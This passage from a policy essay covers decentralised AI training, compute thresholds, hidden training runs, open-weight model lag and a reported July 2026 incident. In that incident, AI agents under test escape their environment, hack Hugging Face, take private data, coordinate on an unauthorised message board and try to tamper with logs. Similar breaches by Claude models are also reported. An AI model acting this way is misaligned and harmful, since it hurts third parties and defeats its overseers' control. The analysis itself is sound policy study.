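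The estimate is sensitive to the growth rates. A 600,000-fold increase is 20-fold a year if it took about four and a half years, but only 14-fold a year if it took five. Ansari's figure for frontier runs is a doubling every six months, or 4-fold a year instead of 5-fold.

| Yearly growth of internet runs | Yearly growth of frontier runs | Years to close a gap of 1,000 | Years to close a gap of 2,000 |
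|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 5-fold | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 20-fold | 4-fold | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| 14-fold | 5-fold | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 10.0 | 11.0 |

The 20-fold growth rate also started from tiny demonstrations, and a few borrowed computers are easier to multiply by 20 than a network worth billions of dollars. To see how long the growth could last, Epoch AI looked at how much computing power other scattered networks had gathered.

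Folding@home, which uses volunteers' computers to simulate proteins for medical research, reached a peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Over 100 days, that speed would total about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. Kryś and colleagues caution that AI training is a very different kind of work, so the figure gives only a rough idea of how much computing power volunteers might supply. A protein simulation divides easily into pieces that computers can finish separately, whereas training requires them to keep exchanging results.

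The other comparison is Bitcoin, whose network pays people to run specialised machines. Epoch AI values the network's equipment at about $30 billion. That would be enough to build an AI site of about a gigawatt, which could train a model using 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Mining machines cannot train AI, so the comparison shows only how much money a network without an owner can attract. Bitcoin pays its miners in a currency that many people want to hold, and a network for AI training would have to offer something as attractive.

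From these cases Epoch AI concludes that internet training runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold, and that their current growth could last three to six years. These figures do not fit together well, because at 20-fold a year, runs would reach even the 5,000-fold limit in less than three years. By then frontier runs would have grown almost 100-fold, and internet runs would still be 20 to 40 times smaller. Epoch AI doubts that decentralised developers will gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

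Nobody knows how much idle hardware a dispersed training run could draw on. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in the world, and the largest single site then held less than 2 per cent of them. Many of those chips must stand idle at times, but their owners would have to be willing to lend them, and a company that has paid for scarce chips normally uses them itself or rents them out.

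### The runs of 2026

Covenant-72B (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest completed training run over the internet with published figures. Covenant AI organised it on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for contributing computing power. Unlike INTELLECT-1, it let anyone join without approval. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

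At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, and about 17 contributed to the average update. Each needed a server with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. But such a server draws at most about 14 kilowatts. Seventeen of them draw about a quarter of a megawatt in total, too little for satellites to detect any of them.

The method worked well technically. Each server trained for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds on the exchange, so the chips were busy about 94.5 per cent of the time. For INTELLECT-1, a model a seventh of the size, the figure was about 82 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent and Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6, although Meta had trained on nearly twice as many tokens. Llama 2 did better on some other tests, including one of everyday reasoning, where it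 scored 84.3 per cent against Covenant-72B's 80.6.

But Llama 2 dates from July 2023. If the threefold yearly gain in efficiency had continued, a good centralised developer in March 2026 would have needed about a twentieth of Llama 2's compute to match it, whereas Covenant AI used more than half. Lidin and colleagues warn that differences in data and training recipes make such comparisons inexact. Still, much of the model's quality relative to Llama 2 probably comes from better training text rather than any advantage of the network. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024, but that it might seem "a bit old fashioned" in 2026.

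The network is also slower than its reported capacity suggests. Epoch AI put that capacity at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second in December 2025, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre's. But the published batch sizes and round times imply that the run took around 80 days, an average of about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. On the assumptions used earlier for Colossus 2, that site could do the whole run in under ten minutes.

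In June 2026 Pluralis trained a model over 40 days on machines that anyone could contribute. *Agora* (2026) counts 330 contributor nodes, most of them consumer graphics cards, together with a few nodes that the operators ran. The model learned almost as well as a centrally trained reference, which is good evidence that ordinary hardware can take part. The amount of compute was much smaller than Covenant AI's:

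| Model | Who supplied the chips | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Approved contributors | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience, first run (2025) | Approved contributors | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Anyone with a suitable server | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Anyone, mostly consumer chips | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² |
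| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Meta | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

Some companies claim to have trained larger models. 0G Labs (2026) said in a press release that it had trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025, using technology it developed with China Mobile. It gave no figure for training compute, which depends on the number of training tokens as well as parameters. Nobody outside 0G Labs appears to have confirmed the result. In March 2026 the company began retraining the model publicly and promised to release the weights.

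*Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), an April blog post by the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz, describes a more ambitious plan, a trillion-parameter run on the network that produced Covenant-72B. No finished model has surfaced. If every parameter were used to process every token, training on 1.1 trillion tokens would take 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still below the European threshold.

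In July an investor's opinion article in Fair Observer, *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), argued that decentralised networks were closing the gap faster than either the United States or China. It notes that home computers are already paid for and can run wherever energy is cheap, and compares the data centre to the mainframe that the personal computer displaced. Its two main examples are the Pluralis run and the 72-billion-parameter model, which it calls a record for parameter count. They show that people can train useful models this way, but both used less than a fiftieth of the compute that Meta used in 2024. The personal computer also succeeded first by doing small jobs cheaply, and decentralised training already works for small models.

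Legal thresholds stay fixed while leading models grow, so networks could cross them long before they caught up with the leading companies. If training compute grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B in March 2026, runs over the internet would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in spring 2027 and 10²⁶ around the end of that year. At 5-fold a year, they would pass 10²⁵ in early 2028 and 10²⁶ in mid-2029. A model of that size would be far behind the best by then, but the law would treat it like the models that lawmakers had in mind. Epoch AI expects decentralised projects to limit how large a model regulators can control if enforcement depends on finding large data centres.

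### Hiding a run on purpose

Public networks recruit contributors openly, but a developer trying to escape regulation would keep the operation secret. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) uses a computer model to estimate that a determined, well-funded developer could exceed every existing compute threshold without a large site, though costs would rise steeply with the size of the run. Rahman works at MIRI, whose researchers drafted the treaty that would ban large training runs, so he is testing an assumption his colleagues relied on.

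Rahman fitted his model to experiments on AI models with at most 16 billion parameters, using at most 16 copies. His conclusions extend to AI models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Some of his assumptions favour the evader, who has enough good text to avoid repeating any, keeps the project secret for up to two years, and never waits for a late or broken machine. Others do not, since he usually assumes that performance gets worse beyond the tested range, and Covenant-72B did better than his early version had assumed. He is confident that the thresholds can be passed but much less sure of the figures above 10²⁶ FLOP, and he thinks the extra cost makes the method unattractive to companies at present.

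Rahman expects little from capping internet speeds or monitoring traffic. He prefers a chip registry, because scattered training wastes compute and so needs more chips, and it is harder to hide more missing chips. He would require owners to register clusters with a lot of memory, even if their computing speed was below the limit. He also proposes rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections, forensic accounting and ordinary intelligence work. Secret projects that last longer and use more sites involve more people who could report them.

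Like the IAEA's reforms of the 1990s, these remedies are meant to find undeclared sites. They would reach much further than the rules Heim and Pilz have in mind. If only a dozen companies matter, governments can leave everyone else alone. If Rahman is right and a government is determined to stop every large run, it has to track clusters of a few dozen chips, including those in universities and hospitals. Mueller's warning about the growth of controls then becomes much harder to answer. The problem is smaller for a government that only wants safety reports from the leading companies, because those companies sell their models openly and would gain little from hiding the training.

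### When nobody can switch it off

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks want governments to be able to stop a dangerous model during training or use. Whether training is centralised or distributed, an official can order the company to stop. Copies of an open-weight model can't be recalled, but Kryś and colleagues point out that running a large model for many users still takes specialised chips, usually in data centres whose owners an official can contact.

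Most training networks have either a server that combines the updates or an organisation that assigns the work. A fully decentralised network would remove that last point of contact. In a peer-to-peer network, the machines do both jobs themselves and check one another's contributions with cryptographic proofs. If one machine disappears, the others reorganise and accept a replacement, which learns what it needs from its neighbours. This makes the network as robust against a court order as against accidents. Start-ups are also working on running finished models this way. Kryś and colleagues think AI agents, which act on their own, would make the problem worse.

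Present networks still depend on central parties or programs. Anyone could join the training of Covenant-72B, but a validator, a program that scores contributions, chose at most 20 of them each round. Contributors exchanged updates through storage rented from Cloudflare, an American company. Covenant AI's staff chose the data and changed the settings during the run when progress stalled. A government could therefore have approached Covenant AI, Cloudflare or the validator's operator. Pluralis also had operator nodes, and Google's method uses a central program.

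Stopping one run might not end the project. Lidin and colleagues published intermediate versions of the model under an open licence, so another group could have continued from the latest one. The network can also outlive its founders. BlockEden.xyz describes the trillion-parameter plan, which followed a governance crisis on the network, as a bet that the payment system matters more than the people who built it. The best precedent for what a ban might achieve is China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining. Bitcoin's computing power fell by about half, then recovered within the year as miners elsewhere replaced the lost machines.

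Payment may be the weak point of such networks. People who lend servers worth hundreds of thousands of dollars expect a return, and governments can regulate the exchanges where contributors turn their tokens into ordinary money. Such regulation would discourage commercial contributors more than volunteers, who would probably supply much less compute. It would not affect a model that the network had already finished.

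### What would settle the dispute

The strongest evidence that a leading model can be trained without a large site would be a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP by independent contributors, each with no more than a few servers. Outside tests would need to show that the model matched centrally trained models of the same year. The developers would also have to publish enough of their logs for others to check how much compute they used, since the number of parameters is a poor guide to it.

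The size of each year's largest internet training run is a useful earlier sign. If the largest at the end of 2025 used between 2.9 × 10²³ and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, growth of 20-fold a year implies a run of between 6 × 10²⁴ and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026. The largest run with published figures is 12 to 25 times smaller than that. One slow year would be weak evidence against the trend, because a single big run could restore it, and the trillion-parameter project may yet produce one. But if no internet run has passed 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2027, the growth assumption behind the five-and-a-half-year estimate will have been wrong.

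A secret run is harder to rule out, since nobody announces one. The most useful evidence would be a count of chips. If a registry could account for nearly all the advanced chips that manufacturers had sold, too few would be left for a large hidden run, whatever the training method. Epoch AI's database of data centres covers only about half of the world's AI computing capacity, so outside analysts cannot yet rule out a hidden run this way. A government could also test its inspectors by having one team train a modest model across several small sites and asking another to find it.

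## Do rules on release reach the harm in time?

Most of the rules now in force apply only once a model reaches the market. They are based on the assumption that a model does little damage while it is still in the laboratory, but in July 2026 an unreleased model attacked a real company.

### Harm before release

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release. In July it tested one of them on 898 hacking problems, using computers that it had tried to isolate from the internet. To see what the model could do, OpenAI applied fewer safeguards than it puts on its products. The model's agents got out, and from 11 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the largest site for model weights.

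OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents, without being told to, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. They were looking for answers to the test, and 93 per cent of the problems they discussed came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Most of the agents already had an answer that would have scored, but they kept going on the mistaken assumption that the marking program would also check how they had found it. Ryan Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the number of agents at about 1,200. They were supposed to work separately, but they shared a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

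OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 12 May, agents started leaving messages for one another on a message board, and later that month an OpenAI team saw some agents using the internet without permission. The staff who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the message board, so they repaired the system and restarted the tests. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

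*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic then searched its own records of 141,006 test runs. Across six of them, the earliest in April, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were supposed to attack invented companies in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside contractor had left a connection open. In four runs a model attacked the same real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another, a model published a malicious program that ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was available. When Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, it had been in touch with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the attacks.

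Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A company that tests on this scale has to expect such accidents even if nearly all of its tests are safe.

Rules on release would have done almost nothing about OpenAI's research model. The company never sold it, so it couldn't count as a defective product, and the AI Act mostly doesn't cover development. Some of the other models were commercial, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied some of Hugging Face's private data to a public page. The Act requires providers of the largest models to report serious incidents, but it defines these mostly as deaths, serious injuries, property damage and disruption of vital services, so the theft of a little data may not count.

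California's law covers models that a developer uses only internally. Most of the incidents that a developer must report under it involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to get round its controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents in July tried to tamper with logs, so this requirement may apply. Even then, OpenAI would only have had to send the state a report. With a compute threshold, officials would probably have known that the model existed, since OpenAI compares it in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not how securely the company tested it.

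Liability fits this case better. OpenAI is easy to find and can pay, and the warnings in May would help Hugging Face if it sued for negligence. Scherer's Act would exempt testing from strict liability only in a closed environment. OpenAI's test environment turned out not to be closed, so under the Act Hugging Face might not have to prove negligence.

To prevent such accidents, a rule would have to apply to the test itself. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government and meet standards for containing them. Anthropic now thinks that companies should secure test environments to the same standard as any other system their models run in. A law could require that, and could make developers show that a test is isolated before it starts and monitor it while it runs. Very few companies run tests like these on models this capable, and officials know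 where to find them. Scherer's doubts about regulating research at its source therefore matter little here, at least until anyone can download a model of the same ability.

A law could also require an independent investigation after an accident. OpenAI invited two outside groups to study the July incident: Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which left out the signs it had missed in May and June. Airlines cannot limit crash investigators in this way. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators need to run the models themselves, read complete records of what the agents did, interview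 staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

Defenders of release rules can reply that a company tests a model for hacking so that it can decide how to release it safely. A law that made such tests expensive might leave everyone knowing less. The harm was also modest, and Anthropic says that the safeguards on its commercial models would have blocked the attacks it found. A regulator that controls access to a market can also ask how a company tested its product, much as a drug regulator asks about clinical trials. This last argument works for models that a company means to sell, but not for a model like OpenAI's, which would never have come before the regulator. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

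### Copies that nobody can recall

A government can have a hosted model switched off quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials feared attackers could get round the safeguards. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

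The order was clumsy, because a rule about foreigners also cut off American customers, but it worked. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic restored Fable at the end of June and promised to let federal agencies test its frontier models before release.

No order could do the same to an open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that the developer cannot repair a safeguard in copies that others hold, and that anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards altogether. AISI's testers had little need to remove them from DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which sometimes refused a hacking task but complied when they asked again.

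A regulator can still act against everyone except the person who runs a private copy. It can order the developer to stop distributing the weights and ask hosting sites to delete them, which makes the model harder to find. It can also regulate the companies that run the model for others, since most businesses would rather rent a model than install one. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* lists Amazon, Microsoft and several smaller firms among the companies that host Chinese open-weight models. A government could require such hosts to block certain requests or stop offering a particular model. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

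The American government has mostly targeted the buyers of Chinese models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes bans on government purchases, and reports that by October 2026 Washington had not put the Chinese developers on its trade blacklist over claims that they copied American models. In November officials were considering whether to make American companies disclose which Chinese models they use, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, says that it runs such models only through approved American hosts. Disclosure may embarrass a company like Airbnb, but it would not stop a criminal who runs a model on his own server.

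Officials would have to act before a model is published, when they could still require tests or a delay. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review of new models for hacking risks covers certain closed models and apparently no open ones. If the purpose is to catch mistakes that nobody can correct later, open models need the review more than closed ones.

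Supporters of open release have two good arguments. The first is that open-weight models help defenders as well as attackers. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, the safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The second is that one country cannot keep such models off the internet if developers elsewhere publish them. In an open letter, American technology companies told policymakers that early restrictions would weaken competition and drive more users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*).

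Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit, answers the first argument in The Next Web's article by saying that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. He does not refute the second argument, which would hold even if every open-weight model did more harm than good. A national rule on publishing weights can still stop that country's companies from being the first to release a dangerous ability. The Manhattan Institute wants American developers to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators have checked the risks. In return, the developers would be protected from antitrust law when they cooperate on security.

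### What the lag buys

Open-weight models have so far trailed the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests, though the true gap may be a little longer. The gap also averaged eight points on the index, about what OpenAI gained between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

AISI compared the hacking ability of two leading Chinese models with that of earlier closed models, using 70 separate tasks and several simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. It concludes that the two models trail by four to seven months, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, has also evaluated GLM-5.2, and Epoch AI has published a separate estimate for hacking in its collection *Open-weight models*.

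| Tester | Open-weight model | What it tested | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best available since January 2026 | General ability | 4 on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated attacks | Nearly 7 |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Separate hacking tasks | 5 |
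| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated attacks | More than 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

These figures are somewhat uncertain in both directions. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost half compared with private ones. But private testers often run open-weight models through outside hosts, which may serve them badly and make the gap look larger. AISI did not try to get the best performance out of the open-weight models. Its simulated networks also had no defenders, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-run company.

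Because of this lag, governments can use what the best closed model does today to forecast roughly what anyone will be able to download in four to seven months. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. At that lag, equally capable open-weight models would appear between August and November. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, but Epoch AI's figure puts it at about the level closed models had reached in January or February, before the April jumps. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match those jumps.

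AISI treats the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get tools of similar quality. If finding the flaws and writing the fixes takes six weeks, a four-month lag leaves users about eleven weeks to install them, and a seven-month lag leaves about twenty-four. Eleven weeks is not much more than Windows users had in 2017, when Microsoft published a fix for a flaw a little over eight weeks before the WannaCry attack exploited it. The attack still disrupted at least a third of the hospital trusts in England.

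Repairs can also help attackers, since a published fix shows where the flaw was. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. Software makers may therefore gain more from shipping repairs faster than from finding more flaws. Price also matters. One full attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model completed much less of it.

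Preparation depends on who gets the closed models early. Anthropic first gave Mythos to a small group of partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. In July 2026 the White House set up a clearinghouse with private companies to deal with software vulnerabilities. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), the administration had begun to decide which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

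Such programmes suit large companies and government agencies, but they do less for foreign hospitals or for the volunteers who maintain much of the world's shared software and have no security department. Even Hugging Face could not get help from the leading American AI systems while it was dealing with an attack by one of them.

To help defenders, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security firms evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for faults. The delay was shorter than the eight weeks that hospitals had in 2017. It was also voluntary, but a government could require a longer one from any developer it can find. AISI's estimate of the lag would be a sensible guide to how much longer it should be.

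The lag is measured from a closed model's release, so it can't be measured for a model that stays unreleased. If companies keep their most capable systems for internal use, as OpenAI did with its research model, outsiders will not know what to prepare for. OpenAI expects open-source models to reach comparable abilities soon. Its report on the incident is a kind of early warning, and requiring companies to disclose such results would make these warnings routine.

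### Leaving a market, moving hardware and moving research

Scherer expected many large companies to move their AI work abroad if rules at home became too strict. Since then, companies have often kept products out of a country and sometimes put their machines elsewhere, but they have hardly ever moved their researchers to escape an AI law.

Europe has the clearest cases of withheld products. Google offered its chatbot Bard in most of the world in May 2023 but not in the European Union until July. In June 2024 Meta postponed its AI assistant there after the Irish data protection regulator objected to its plans to train on users' posts, and it released a limited version in March 2025. Apple held back its AI features for European iPhones in 2024, citing the EU's competition rules for large platforms, and introduced them the following spring. Meta also refused to license the image-reading versions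 of its Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 models to people and companies based in the EU, although a licence does not physically prevent copying.

Most of these delays were due to data protection and competition law, and few to the AI Act. The companies lost some months of sales and European users were somewhat worse off for the wait, but most of the products did arrive. Waiting did not let the companies escape the law, because they had to comply with it when they launched. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave.

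Governments can also force a product out of a market. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks, until it had added privacy notices and an age check. The authority had less success with DeepSeek. When it asked the company in January 2025 what it did with users' data, DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, but by then the app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

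Italy's block on DeepSeek covered the company's own service but not the model's weights, which anyone could download from Hugging Face, so an Italian firm could keep using the model through another host. That was arguably the right result, since the authority objected to data going to China, and a copy hosted in Milan sends none there. The same block would do very little if the danger lay in what the model could do. South Korea had a better outcome with the app. Downloads stopped there in February 2025 and resumed in April after DeepSeek had changed its privacy practices.

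A developer can move its training abroad more easily than it can move the company. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives, each carrying about 80 terabytes of data, to train a model on rented servers there. They were avoiding export controls, not a safety rule, but their trip shows how little a developer has to carry to use machines in another country.

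American companies seem to choose sites for data centres more for electricity and land than for rules on AI. The five largest data centres are all in the United States, and none is in California, New York or Illinois, the three states with laws on frontier developers. This isn't evidence that companies are avoiding those laws, which apply to a company wherever its computers are. Local rules on pollution may have some influence. For Colossus 2 in Memphis, xAI placed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, where regulators let it run them for a time as temporary equipment without the usual air permit. Companies also plan very large sites in the Gulf, where energy is cheap and governments have money to invest, but they need American approval to send chips there.

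There is almost no evidence that companies move research to avoid AI rules. In the best-known relocation, Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. American limits on investment in Chinese AI appear to have been a main reason, along with access to American technology. Since the EU adopted the AI Act, OpenAI and Anthropic have opened or enlarged offices in Europe, some of them in EU countries. When the June order shut down its best models, Anthropic had as strong a motive to leave the United States as any company has had, but it promised closer cooperation with the government instead. Bove points out that it depended on federal contracts and was preparing to go public.

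Scherer's prediction has not yet had a fair test. He was writing about rules on research, and the AI Act exempts most research, so a company that keeps its European customers gains nothing by moving its laboratory out of Europe. Binding standards for testing unreleased models would change this, because they would apply to the laboratory wherever the company sold its models.

In a small precedent from biology, President Bush restricted federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells in 2001, and Roger Pedersen, a leading researcher in the field, left San Francisco for Cambridge, England. Few prominent scientists followed him. Three years later California's voters approved $3 billion for the same research, which gave those who had remained a reason to stay.
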